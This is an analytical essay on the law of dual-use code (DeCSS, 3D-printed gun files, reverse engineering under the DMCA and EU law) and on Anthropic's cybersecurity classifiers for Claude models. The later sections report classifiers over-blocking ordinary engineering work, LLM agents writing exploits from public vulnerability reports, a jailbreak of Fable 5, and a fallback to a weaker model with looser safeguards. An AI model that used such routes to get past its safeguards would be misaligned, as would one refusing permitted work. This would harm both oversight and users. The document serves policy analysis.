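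The English version of a program has all the information that the C version has, and a competent programmer could turn one into the other in an afternoon or so, although most people would draw the line between them. The State Department had evidently seen this when it refused to release Bernstein's prose instructions. A text is less useful to a copier if it leaves things out, such as an explanation that mentions only that CSS has a short key and a badly designed cipher. A rule that draws the line there depends on completeness, so it would treat even a haiku as a working tool if the haiku were complete.

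The gallery doesn't establish Touretzky's intended conclusion that no version could be suppressed without suppressing them all. Laws often draw lines along a continuum, as speed limits do, and running a program is much easier than coding one from verse. The gallery does show that a format's name is a poor guide to where the line should go. The right-hand column is a better guide because it measures the work left to do.

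### Files ready for insertion

A federal rule on 3D-printed guns comes close to using that right-hand column. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes computer files for firearms, including a single-shot plastic pistol called the Liberator. The State Department once treated such files as munitions. The Trump administration moved control of many of them to the Commerce Department in 2020, but a court order delayed the change for files that could be used to print guns. The order ended on 26 May 2021 (Federal Register, 2021).

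The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 734.7 Published*, in paragraph (c), keeps firearm files under control even after publication if they meet all of these conditions:

- The file is software or technology for producing a firearm, or its frame or receiver, the part that houses the firing mechanism.
- Someone has made it available by posting it on the internet.
- It is in an electronic format "such as AMF or G-code".
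- It is "ready for insertion" into a computer-controlled machine tool, a 3D printer or similar equipment that uses the file to make the part.

G-code lists movements for a machine, and AMF describes the shape of an object. People use both formats to make brackets and toys, so a rule based on format alone would catch many harmless files and miss the same gun in an unlisted format. The first condition excludes files for harmless objects such as toys. The readiness condition exempts engineering drawings, textbook chapters and half-finished models, which all leave a person with skilled work to do. It also makes the list of formats less important, because the listed formats are only examples.

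Readiness is still a matter of degree, and it depends partly on the file and partly on what other software people have. Most 3D printers can't follow an AMF file until a program called a slicer turns the shape into movements. Since the rule names AMF as an example, a file evidently counts as ready even when software has to perform one more automatic step. By that reasoning, C source code is also ready for anyone who has a compiler.

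New Jersey's law of November 2018 applies earlier in the process. It makes it a crime to distribute a digital model that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a gun or gun part, if the recipient is in the state and is not a registered or licensed gun manufacturer. The law explicitly covers computer-aided design files, which Defense Distributed says are not ready for a printer. It also covers distribution "by any means". In August 2018, after the state's attorney general ordered the company to stop publishing the files, it began mailing them to customers on USB drives and memory cards.

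Defense Distributed argued that "may be used" is hopelessly vague, because a file that one programmer can use is worthless to another. On 12 February 2026 the Third Circuit, the appeals court that covers New Jersey, rejected this argument. Judge Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, held that the law concerns what the file can do, "irrespective of any other uses it may have", and that a jury can decide that as a question of fact. This is fair for a file that prints a receiver without changes. But the company had a point about a design that an expert would need a week to correct, because whether it can be used might depend on who is correcting it.

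The free speech claim also failed, on grounds that cast doubt on the older cases. Krause agreed that the First Amendment can cover code, but held that a court cannot presume it does. Anyone claiming the protection must show that the use of code at issue is expressive, and "purely functional code" with no actual or intended expressive use is not protected. In its complaint, the company had grouped machine-ready files, design files and plain text about assembling guns without explaining how anyone used them to communicate. It had declined the trial judge's offer to let it add those facts.

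Under Krause's test, a professor who posts a receiver file to teach a class may be engaging in protected speech, while a shop that supplies the same file to hobbyists may not be. New Jersey's law is still mainly an artifact rule, with an identity rule for licensed manufacturers. But the constitutional limit on the law now depends on how people use the file, which is close to a test of purpose. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026), the ruling improves technology companies' chances of protecting their code if judges find the code expressive enough.

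The Third Circuit refused to rehear the case in April, and on 10 August Defense Distributed asked the Supreme Court to take it, according to the Court's docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026). In its petition, Defense Distributed (2026) asks whether the First Amendment covers communicative code "without more" and argues that the appeals courts now disagree. Edwards (2026) reported on 25 September, in *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*, that the justices had directed New Jersey to respond. This shows some interest in the case, but the Court may still decline it.

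### Explaining an attack and writing one

AI companies draw a similar line between text that explains and code that runs. Anthropic's published rules for Claude Fable 5, a model released to the public in 2026, sort security work into four categories by risk. Its classifiers are meant to block exploit development, but not "high-level descriptions of cyber activity" or questions about historical vulnerabilities. Under these rules, a student can ask how the Morris worm got into a machine, but can't ask for a program that gets in the same way.

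The rules also distinguish between describing a working tool and building one from a description. Anthropic treats taking malware apart to describe how it works as benign, defensive work. It prohibits writing or even debugging malware, which rules out building it from a description.

Anthropic blocks automatic exploit generation because attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a public vulnerability report or from the patch that fixes the flaw. Software companies publish both so that customers will update, and a patch almost always shows where the faulty code is. For years, the main protection for customers who updated slowly was the expert time needed to turn a report into an exploit.

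In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), Fang, Bindu and colleagues measured how much of that protection remains by testing a GPT-4 agent on 15 known flaws. The agent exploited 87% of them when given their public descriptions and 7% without the descriptions. The sample is tiny, but the gap is hard to explain unless the descriptions supplied most of what the agent needed.

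Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues tried it on a larger scale in *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025). They gave their system 841 entries from 2024 and 2025 in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known flaws. One group of AI agents collected the public information on a flaw, another rebuilt the vulnerable software, another wrote an exploit, and a checker tested whether it worked. The system succeeded on 428 entries, or 51%, at an average cost of $2.77 each. It needs software it can download and run, so the result is weak evidence about flaws in routers or industrial machinery.

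Security researchers Efi Weiss and Nahman Khayet reported in August 2025 that models given an advisory and the matching patch could produce a working exploit in 10 to 15 minutes for about a dollar. They tested only a small set of open-source packages, so this is better evidence of speed and cost than of how often the models succeed.

*CyberGym* (2025), by Wang, Shi and colleagues, tests models on 1,507 past flaws from 188 open-source projects. The model gets a written description of each flaw and the unpatched source code, and must produce an input that crashes the old version but not the repaired one. The best combination of model and agent software in the original study succeeded on 11.9% of the flaws. In February 2026 Anthropic reported about 67% for Claude Opus 4.6. Turning a crash into an exploit takes more work, but a written description helps most with producing the crash.

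All of these models are now out of date, so for current ones the success rates are more likely too low than too high.

### A rule for the conversion step

In a footnote to *Corley*, the Second Circuit noted testimony from Andrew Appel, a Princeton computer scientist, that programs could already translate English descriptions into source code. The court called these programs rudimentary but expected them to improve. It reasoned that if English instructions are protected as speech even when a machine can run them, code can't lose that protection just because it is runnable.

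The same fact can support the opposite conclusion. The court allowed the regulation of DeCSS because code, unlike a recipe, needs no human understanding to produce its result. If a model supplies the understanding, a vulnerability report needs none from its reader, who only has to decide to use it. By that reasoning, a government could treat the report as a tool, or a dimensioned drawing of a receiver as "ready for insertion" once a common program can turn it into G-code. Fletcher raised this worry about spoken commands in 1999, and it is more pressing now.

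Restricting the descriptions would do more harm than good, though. Defenders need a report to know what to fix, and the restriction would fail against any attacker who saw the report even once. Anthropic cites the US government's position that disclosing a newly found flaw is in the national interest in the vast majority of cases.

A better reply is to restrict the act of converting a description into a tool, rather than the description itself. Anthropic's block on exploit generation works this way. Anyone may read the advisory or ask the model to explain it, but the model is not supposed to turn it into an exploit. This answers most of the examples in Touretzky's gallery, because the rule applies whether the user submits C, English or haiku, if the output is a working program. Kaplan could hardly have used such a rule, because people compiled DeCSS on their own computers, where nobody could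 refuse them. A company that runs a model on its own servers handles every request, so it can refuse.

That advantage disappears when people run a model on their own machines, where converting a description is as private as compiling was in 1999. The rule also blocks defenders, such as the engineer with the 200 old routers or anyone who needs an exploit to check that a patch works. Anthropic acknowledges this, listing penetration testing and bug bounties among the work it blocks. It says the legitimate case differs from the harmful one in who is doing the work and under what authority. It expects to keep blocking such requests until it has better ways to limit access to people it knows are trustworthy, which would mean adding an identity rule.

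A model can answer a question about a flaw by naming the faulty function, explaining what kind of input would break it, outlining an attack in prose, supplying an input that crashes the program, or writing the finished exploit. Each answer leaves the user a little less to do than the one before. Because it is uncertain where to draw the line, Anthropic's classifiers block requests that don't look clearly safe, including some that the company would prefer to allow. Anthropic calls this a safety margin, and made it wider for Fable 5 than for its earlier models.

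## Reverse engineering of compiled code in copyright law

Software companies usually sell binaries and keep the source code private, so an outsider who wants to know how a program works has to start from the binary. Courts were deciding whether copyright law allows this long before AI models could do the work.

### Accolade and the Sega cartridges

Accolade, a video game publisher, wanted to sell games for Sega's Genesis console. A licence would have made Sega the exclusive manufacturer of all Accolade's games, so Accolade decided to work out the console's requirements itself. Its engineers bought a console and three game cartridges, wired a decompiler into the console's circuitry and printed out the code. They looked for parts that all three games shared, then changed the code and ran it again to see what happened. By their account, the manual they wrote described only how to work with the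 console and contained none of Sega's code. Accolade wrote its own games from the manual.

Sega then released a console that ran a cartridge only if the letters S-E-G-A appeared at the right place in the program. Accolade's engineers went back to Sega's code, found the sequence and put it in a header of 20 to 25 bytes. Accolade's games were 500,000 to 1.5 million bytes long, and its employees said the header was the only part they had copied from Sega.

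Sega sued Accolade in October 1991. In April 1992, a trial judge ordered Accolade to stop disassembling Sega's programs and to recall its games. Belgard wrote in *Microprocessor Report* that the ruling "effectively outlawed" disassembly. The Ninth Circuit reversed it within months.

In *Sega Enterprises Ltd. v. Accolade Inc*, Judge Stephen Reinhardt (1992) accepted much of Sega's case. He agreed that the printouts and computer files were copies, and that copying can infringe even if none of the copied material reaches the final product. He also found that the right of someone who owns a copy of a program to load it into a computer does not extend to disassembling it. Accolade won only on fair use, which lets courts excuse some copying after weighing its purpose, the kind of work, the amount taken and the effect on the market.

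Copyright protects the way a programmer expresses an idea, but not the idea itself or anything purely functional, such as the signal a console requires. The fair use argument rests on the fact that the ideas in a game cartridge, unlike those in a novel, can't be extracted without copying. People can't read machine code in any useful quantity, and a disassembler has to store the program and write out a translation, which makes two copies. If every such copy infringed, Sega would control the ideas in its programs as well as the expression, much as if it held a patent, without having met the requirements for one.

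Reinhardt therefore held that disassembly is fair use if it is "the only means of access" to the unprotected parts and the copier has "a legitimate reason" for wanting them. The test considers both necessity and purpose, but the program's form affects only necessity. A form that is harder to read helps the person disassembling the program, because it strengthens the justification for translating it. Anthropic's rule for AI models has the opposite effect.

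A month earlier the Federal Circuit, which mainly hears patent cases, had taken a similar view of disassembly in a dispute between Atari Games and Nintendo, but Atari lost. Tener (1993) explains in *Comparison of Atari and Sega as to Copyright Infringement by Reverse Engineering* that Atari's reverse engineering would have been fair use if Atari had not also illicitly obtained a copy of Nintendo's source code. Atari had bought the binary it disassembled, but its lawyers got the source code from the Copyright Office by falsely stating that they needed it for a lawsuit.

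### Connectix and the meaning of "necessary"

In 1998 Connectix began writing Virtual Game Station, a program that let people play Sony PlayStation games on a Macintosh. The program needed a substitute for Sony's BIOS, the software built into the console. Connectix's engineers bought a PlayStation, copied the BIOS from a chip inside it, ran it on a simulated console and watched the signals it exchanged with other programs. When that failed, they disassembled parts of it. Connectix also asked Sony for technical help to finish the program, but Sony declined.

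Judge William Canby (2000), in *Sony Computer Entertainment v. Connectix Corporation*, described four ways to study a program: reading about it, watching it run, examining its instructions in a file, and examining them one at a time while it runs. All but the first require a copy, if only in the computer's memory. Sony published little about the BIOS, which displays nothing on the screen as it works, so Connectix could not learn what it did without copying it.

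Sony replied that Connectix had made more copies than it needed. The engineers could have disassembled the whole BIOS once and written their own version, but they loaded Sony's into memory every time they started their computers. Canby held that the necessity requirement applies to the method, not the number of times someone uses it. Connectix could have avoided most of the copies by leaving its computers switched on, so a rule based on the number of copies "could be easily manipulated". It would also push engineers towards slower methods without protecting anything copyright is meant to protect.

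Canby also refused to distinguish between studying the BIOS and using it to develop a product, because Accolade had done both.

The two companies before the Ninth Circuit wanted to make compatible products and were not looking for security flaws. The court's reasoning still fits the search for flaws quite well, since a missing length check is a fact about how a program functions and nobody can own it. But a later court could treat that purpose differently.

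### Digital locks and three exceptions

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) added a second obstacle to reverse engineering in 1998. Section 1201, in the U.S. Code chapter *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*, forbids circumventing a technological measure, such as encryption or a password check, that controls access to a copyrighted work. An engineer whose disassembly is fair use can therefore still break the law by decrypting the file first. Congress wrote several permanent exceptions, three of which bear on reverse engineering.

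| Condition turns on | Interoperability, 1201(f) | Encryption research, 1201(g) | Security testing, 1201(j) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artifact | A computer program | An encrypted copy of a published work | A computer, system or network |
| Purpose | Solely to make an independently created program work with others | To advance knowledge of encryption or help develop encryption products | Solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw in good faith |
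| Identity | Someone with a lawful right to use the program | Someone who lawfully obtained the copy; training or employment in the field counts in their favour | No condition |
| Authorisation | Not required | The researcher must try to get it, but need not succeed | Required from the computer's owner or operator |
| Necessity | The information was not already readily available | The research requires the circumvention | No condition |

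All three also require that the person not infringe copyright. None distinguishes source code from binaries, but in practice they mostly apply to binaries because companies seldom distribute source code behind a lock.

The interoperability exception allows the kind of reverse engineering Accolade did on locked programs. An engineer may build a tool to get past the lock if compatibility requires one, and may share the tool and the findings with others for the same purpose. Compatibility has to be the sole purpose, so the exception does not cover a person who only wants to know whether the program is safe.

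The encryption exception covers research on flaws in encryption that protects copyrighted works. It was a concession to the field's adversarial way of working. The National Academies' *The Digital Dilemma* (2000) describes how one researcher proposes a protection and others attack it to find its weaknesses before anyone relies on it. But most security flaws, including the one in `echo`, don't involve encryption. In 2001 the recording industry warned the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten that he risked a DMCA suit if he presented a paper on breaking its music watermarks. He withdrew the paper from one conference, went to court, and presented it at another conference that August. Watermarks hide a signal in the music without scrambling it, so he could not be sure the exception covered him.

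A court also has to consider whether the researcher spread the results in a way that advances knowledge or in a way that helps people infringe. Digital Law Online, a legal treatise, places a scientific paper at one end of this range and an unexplained circumvention program at the other. The easier it is for a non-technical person to use the result, the weaker the claim to the exception. The amount of work left to do was also the measure that worked best for the DeCSS gallery, but here it is one of several factors and cannot decide the case alone.

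The security testing exception comes closest to covering vulnerability research. A company that hires someone to test its own network plainly qualifies, but it is less clear whether an independent researcher does. A court must consider whether the tester used the findings solely to improve the owner's security or shared them directly with the developer. Neither factor describes publishing a warning to the product's other owners. The testing must also comply with other laws, including the federal hacking statute.

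### The ban on tools

Section 1201 separately forbids people to make or supply tools for circumvention. A tool falls under the ban if it meets any one of these tests:

- Its maker primarily designed or produced it to circumvent.
- It has only limited commercially significant purpose or use apart from circumvention.
- The supplier markets it for circumvention, or knowingly works with someone who does.

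The phrase "primarily designed" refers to the toolmaker's purpose, not the user's. Ghidra is safe on this test because people use it on many kinds of files that have no lock. A script that only decrypts one manufacturer's firmware is at risk, even if everyone who downloads it owns the device and wants to repair it. The ban on tools is in one respect wider than the ban on circumvention. If a lock prevents copying but not access, the law prohibits trafficking in tools to break it but permits breaking it, as the Copyright Alliance, an industry group, points out.

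The test can protect an explanation that contains working code. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, sued in 2016 because he wanted to publish a book on security research that included code for getting past locks. The government eventually conceded that the book would not violate the ban, and in 2022 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused him an injunction. His fellow plaintiff Andrew Huang, who wanted to sell a device for getting at encrypted video, received no such assurance. The difference lay in what each man had designed his work to do, rather than in the medium, as it had with Karn's book and diskette, so an electronic edition of Green's book would presumably have been just as safe.

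### From a list of devices to a purpose

Every three years the Librarian of Congress, on the advice of the Copyright Office, can temporarily exempt people from the ban on circumvention if it would keep them from using works lawfully. Congress required the Librarian to define each exemption by "a particular class of works". At first the Office read this as an artifact rule, so it defined classes by the features of the works and refused to consider who would use them or why.

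The U.S. Copyright Office changed its position in 2006, when it wanted to let film professors copy clips from DVDs without letting everyone do so. A rule based only on the kind of work could not distinguish professors from pirates, because both wanted to copy the same discs. The Office decided that it could "refine a class by reference to the use or user", a passage it quotes in its 2024 rule, *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems for Access Control*.

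Security research went through the same change more slowly. The 2006 exemption covered music CDs whose copy protection had opened security holes in customers' computers, and one in 2010 covered video games for PCs. In 2015 the Office considered a much broader class, which Matthew Green quoted in his filing as covering "computer programs, databases, and devices". The Librarian adopted a narrower exemption for consumer devices, motorised land vehicles and implanted medical devices, according to the IP Intelligence Report's *The Give and Take of the 2015 Library of Congress Sec 1201* (2015). To give other government agencies time to review the exemption, researchers had to wait 12 months before using it, except on voting machines.

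In 2018 the Librarian dropped the list of devices. The exemption has since covered any program on a lawfully acquired device, and any program on a computer whose owner or operator agrees to the research. The researcher must act in good faith and solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, work in an environment designed to avoid harm to the public, and use the results mainly to improve security. In 2021 the Librarian removed a condition that the research violate no other law. A researcher can still face a claim under the hacking statute, but violating that statute no longer also violates the DMCA. The 2024 renewal left the exemption's scope unchanged.

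The main gap is that the triennial exemptions permit circumvention but provide no defence to the ban on supplying tools for it. A researcher who can't write a decryption program must get one from someone else, who is protected only if one of the permanent exceptions applies.

In 2024 the Librarian refused to extend the exemptions to "trustworthiness" research on AI systems, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). However, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* reports that the Office found several common techniques do not violate section 1201 on their own, including prompts that get past a model's safeguards and the use of new accounts to regain access. An exemption from section 1201 also could not stop AI companies from closing accounts and enforcing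 their terms of service, which is how they mostly obstruct such research. Johnson's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* (2026) reports that in January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay researchers for reporting flaws, offered companies a voluntary framework for good-faith AI research.

The next exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) reports 43 petitions for renewal. On 28 October 2026, the Office announced that it intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for medical device repair, so the security research exemption is likely to continue. Gayed's *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (2026) counts another 25 petitions for new or wider exemptions, on subjects including captioning, smart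 TVs, video games and repair. The first comments are due on 7 December.

### Decompilation in European law

The European Union's software directive, 2009/24/EC, distinguishes between observing a program and decompiling it. Under Article 5(3), anyone with a right to use a program may observe, study and test how it functions to work out the ideas behind it, as long as they do so while loading, running or storing it as they are entitled to. In *SAS Institute v. World Programming* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice applied this to a company that had studied a licensed copy of a rival's statistics software, without decompiling it, and written a program that behaved the same way.

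Article 6 allows decompilation only when it is indispensable for making an independently created program work with others. The person decompiling a program must have a right to use it, must not already have the information readily available, and may decompile only the parts needed for compatibility. They may not use what they learn for anything else, or pass it on except where compatibility requires. These conditions are considerably stricter than Reinhardt's test, which accepts any legitimate reason. But contract terms that take away the rights in Article 5(3) or Article 6 are void. American courts have been more willing to enforce such terms. In *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003), the Federal Circuit upheld a licence term that banned reverse engineering.

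Article 6 doesn't cover a customer who decompiles a program to fix it. Selor, the Belgian government's recruitment office, used applications built by a company called Top System and decompiled part of the software to switch off a defective function. Top System sued, arguing that Article 6 permits decompilation only for compatibility. In *Top System v. Belgium* (2021), the Court of Justice ruled that a lawful purchaser may also decompile a program to correct errors, without meeting the conditions of Article 6. Article 5(1) lets the purchaser do what is necessary to use a program for its intended purpose, "including for error correction", and the Court reasoned that correcting an error usually requires access to the code. The case arose under the 1991 version of the directive, which had the same rule.

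The purchaser may decompile only as far as the correction requires, and may not use the results for another purpose. The right does not apply if the purchaser can lawfully get the source code, because decompilation is then unnecessary. As in *Sega*, the lack of source code is part of what justifies decompilation. A contract may regulate how the purchaser corrects errors, for example by requiring the supplier to do it, but may not rule out correction altogether.

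### A hospital engineer with a faulty pump

Suppose a hospital owns 300 infusion pumps, which deliver drugs at a set rate. The manufacturer supplies the pumps' firmware only as an encrypted binary. Nurses report that a pump restarts when someone enters a very long patient name, and the hospital's engineer suspects a buffer overflow. He takes a spare pump to his workshop.

| What the engineer does | United States | European Union |
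|---|---|---|
| Types long names to reproduce the restart | Allowed | Allowed, whatever the contract says |
| Decrypts and decompiles the firmware to find the cause | Probably allowed, unless the licence forbids it | Allowed as far as the correction requires, subject to the contract |
| Searches the rest of the firmware for other flaws | Probably allowed on the same terms | Uncertain |
| Gives his decryption program to other hospitals | Risky | Less risky if the program has another legitimate purpose |

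In the United States, the researcher needs a legal basis both for copying the code and for bypassing the lock. *Sega* supports the copying because he can't get the source code and has a legitimate reason to study the program. The Copyright Office's position also helps, because the Office can recommend exemptions only for uses that are likely to be lawful, and it has recommended one for security research in four successive rounds. He can bypass the lock under that exemption, or under the permanent exception for security testing if the hospital authorises the work. He could not have used the 2015 version of the research exemption, because a hospital pump is neither a consumer device nor an implant.

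He might also turn to the exemption for medical device repair, but it defines repair as restoring a device to its original specifications, so fixing an overflow that was in the firmware when the pump left the factory does not clearly qualify. The exemption is also contested. The Librarian adopted it in 2021 and renewed it in 2024, and two manufacturers' associations sued. On 1 September 2026 the D.C. Circuit ruled against them and accepted the Library's view that access for repair is likely fair use as reasonable, according to Mealey's *D.C. Circuit Affirms Medical Device Repair Exemption For DMCA* (2026). Eight weeks later the Office removed the exemption from automatic renewal.

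Gayed writes that AdvaMed, one of the associations, had told the Office that diagnostic software and maintenance documents are different works from the software that runs the device, that different digital locks protect them, and that manufacturers sell access to them separately. If the Office accepts this, the engineer's right to repair a pump could depend on which file he opens. The manufacturers are in effect asking for a rule based on artifact type within a rule based on purpose, and they have a commercial reason to want one.

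In Europe, the restart gives him a clear basis for decompiling, because the Court in *Top System* treated an error as a defect that makes a program malfunction. His wider search is harder to justify, because a hidden vulnerability causes no malfunction until an attacker uses it, and he doesn't yet know whether one exists. He could argue that a pump open to tampering is unfit for its intended purpose. That seems like common sense, but the Court has not decided the point. Under Article 5(3), he can keep testing the running pump with unusual inputs, which can find some of the same flaws more slowly.

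The directive is more lenient about his decryption program. It targets circulating, or possessing for commercial purposes, means whose "sole intended purpose" is to help people remove or circumvent a program's protection without authorisation. This test is narrower than "primarily designed", so a program that also checks firmware for errors might well fall outside it.

If the engineer gave the decrypted firmware to Claude Opus 5 and asked it to find the flaw, Anthropic's classifier would block the search, although both legal systems would probably let him do the same work by hand. That is a fair criticism of the classifier's precision, but it doesn't prove the classifier wrong, because these laws are meant to protect authors, not patients. Under *Sega*, a court weighs the harm to the market for the program, and a burglar who decompiles pump firmware to get into the hospital's network costs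 the manufacturer few if any sales. He would probably still lose a copyright suit because he has no legitimate reason for copying the firmware, but the manufacturer would have to catch him first, and the suit would compensate it for the copying, not for harm to patients. The judges didn't have to estimate what share of the people who decompile programs are burglars, and they could hear evidence about one company's reasons after the copying. An AI company has to decide before the search begins, usually with only the file and the request.

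## AI models that search source code but not binaries for flaws

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its cybersecurity classifier made no exception for source code. According to The Hacker News (2026), Anthropic designed the classifier to block all kinds of offensive work, including reconnaissance and finding flaws as well as writing exploits. Anthropic soon had to withdraw the model because a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards) had led the US government to impose export controls. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that the model returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the jailbreak in over 99% of cases.

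Anthropic then published what it wanted the classifiers to do, in four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, hiding from antivirus software, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses), writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
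| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find, scanning publicly accessible systems, testing encryption protocols | Allow many requests, but block "a large fraction" |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, fixing known flaws, responding to break-ins, reverse engineering malware | Allow, apart from false positives |

These are mostly act rules. Ransomware is in the top row because it is far more useful to attackers than to defenders. Anthropic accepts that defenders regularly use some of the other techniques in that row, but prohibits them anyway because they are so common in real attacks.

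Searching for vulnerabilities appears in two rows, and which one applies doesn't depend on whether the program is source code or a binary. Anthropic treats a search as high-risk if it is "high-uplift", meaning that it would find flaws other widely available models would miss. This criterion is sensible but very hard to check, because the classifier has to act before the search is over, when nobody knows which flaws the program contains or how well hidden they are.

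How serious a jailbreak is also changes over time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find it then would have been serious if no other tool could have found it. The same jailbreak would not help an attacker today, because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

### The safety margin

The safety margin adds to what the categories block. Suppose a classifier gives each request a danger score from 0 to 100. If Anthropic blocked only requests that scored above 60, it would miss an attack that scored 50. Lowering the threshold to 20 would add a safety margin from 20 to 60, which would catch that attack but also stop a developer whose ordinary bug fix scored 30.

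Anthropic blocks many requests in the low-risk category, even though it says the category doesn't greatly concern it, because the margin overlaps heavily with that category. The company can also change the margin without changing the policy, so two models with the same policy can block very different numbers of people.

### The exception for source code

Claude Opus 5 came out on 24 July. Its safety report, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), describes the same cybersecurity policy as Fable 5's, with one exception. Users at every access level may use the model to search source code for vulnerabilities, but classifiers still block the same search in compiled binaries.

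Anthropic permits searching source code because, it argues, finding bugs is a core part of developing software securely, and professionals and hobbyists will release fewer flaws if they can do it with a good model. It blocks searching binaries, which it calls "more commonly an offensive technique", but it gives no figures for this.

The exception changed Anthropic's policy. Earlier in July, Anthropic had wanted to keep high-uplift searches from the general public, whether the program was source code or a binary. Opus 5 finds flaws about as well as Mythos 5, the restricted version of Fable 5, so some of its searches would presumably have counted as high-uplift. The new rule lets anyone ask for even the most obscure flaw in source code, but requires special access to ask for even an obvious one in a binary. The advantage for Anthropic is that a classifier can apply this criterion before the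 search begins.

The act rules still limit what a model will do when a user submits source code. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, includes a test that shows roughly where the limit is. Gray Swan, a security firm, ran an automated attacker on 24 scenarios, each with a single file of code that contained a known flaw. The attacker got the model to identify the flaws and, in some scenarios, to write an input that demonstrated one, both of which Anthropic permits. It did not get a working exploit.

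The engineer with the 200 routers wanted a list of flaws and an input to trigger each. She could apparently have had both if the manufacturer had left her the source code.

### Probe, classifier and fallback

Anthropic enforces this rule by judging the conversation in two stages. A script that recognised the opening bytes of a binary could not enforce it, because programmers routinely produce binaries as they compile and test their work, and Anthropic objects only to searching them for flaws. A user can also paste a binary's contents into the conversation as text, which the script could miss.

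Anthropic first screens all traffic with a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's activations as input. Activations are the numbers a model computes as it reads and writes, and they encode what it is working on. Because the model has already computed them, the probe takes little extra compute.

Traffic that the probe flags goes to a second classifier, a language model. The two classifiers' outputs together determine whether the conversation is blocked. Anthropic trained the second classifier on examples of forbidden exchanges, then on versions altered to resemble the jailbreaks that worry the company most, and then on attacks generated by its automated testers. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which a model works by itself, because those make widespread abuse possible.

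The written rule is therefore clearer than its enforcement. A user knows whether she has a binary, but she can't know whether the system will classify "why does this program crash when I type a long name?" as benign debugging or as the start of a vulnerability search.

When a request to Opus 5 is blocked in Anthropic's own applications, it passes by default to Opus 4.8, an older model. Developers who connect their own software to Opus 5 can turn on the same fallback; otherwise they get a refusal. Opus 4.8 finds fewer flaws but has looser safeguards, so it may well carry out some of the searches of binaries that Opus 5 would not.

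If so, the rule does more to limit how strong a model a stranger can use on a binary than to stop him from searching it. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about cyber work in general on Fable 5.1. The classifiers fired consistently on all its tests of cyber capability, so the model performed almost exactly as well as Opus 4.8, and Anthropic concluded that it gave attackers nothing extra. This is another form of the uplift test, since attackers still get help, but only help they could already buy.

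Before Opus 5's release, Anthropic and outside firms tried to bypass the safeguards. They found no general method, although one firm completed a single task with prompts tailored to that task.

### Fewer interruptions

Based on its own testing, Anthropic expected Opus 5's classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. The exception for source code accounts for only part of that expected reduction. Anthropic also retuned the classifiers to interfere less with ordinary defensive work, such as patching known flaws and responding to break-ins. To check this, it took real conversations about cybersecurity with two older models and used a language model to pick out the purely defensive ones. Opus 5's classifiers blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5's.

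Anthropic also compiled examples of harmful requests, and the Opus 5 classifiers did nearly as well on them as Fable 5's. If 85% of the interventions can be removed with so little loss, most of what Fable 5 blocked was probably not harmful by Anthropic's own definition. thezvi, who was resigned to the safeguards in general, called the exception "a key improvement".

Frontier-Bench gives a more concrete picture of what the classifiers cost people doing other work. It has 74 difficult tasks that a model carries out through a command line, with an emphasis on science and engineering, such as physics simulation, computer-aided design and formal proofs. Anthropic ran four of its models and one of OpenAI's on it:

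| Model | Average score | Calls flagged | Attempts affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 33.7% | 42% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.4% | 5% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.7% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17% | Not reported | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 37.5% | None | None |

Few of these tasks sound like hacking, so a model that trips a safety classifier on a quarter of its attempts would be very frustrating to work with. The affected attempts accounted for at least 42% of Fable 5's calls, so they were longer than average. This suggests that the classifiers mainly interrupted the big jobs people most want to hand over.

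However, the drop from 42% to 5% overstates the effect of the cyber rule because the figures cover all the safety classifiers, including those for biology. Fable 5 had stricter biology safeguards than Opus 5, and Frontier-Bench includes computational biology. The scores also need careful interpretation because flagged calls went to Opus 4.8, a much weaker model, which may partly explain why Fable 5 scored lower than Opus 5.

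GPT-5.6 Sol never set off a classifier on a benchmark of physics simulations and machine parts, so OpenAI's classifiers evidently interfere with ordinary engineering work less often than Anthropic's did with Fable 5. These tasks give a model little reason to search a binary for flaws, so the result is weak evidence about what OpenAI lets an unverified user do with one.

### What the vulnerability test measured

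Anthropic also directly tested the distinction between source code and binaries. It sampled requests to find vulnerabilities from traffic that its monitoring probes had flagged, graded them with a language model, and reported the results for source code and binaries separately. Opus 5 blocked far fewer source code searches than Fable 5 did, but only slightly fewer binary searches.

This is decent evidence that the classifier can tell the two apart in real conversations. A classifier trained on attacks might easily have kept blocking both, or let both through once Anthropic relaxed it.

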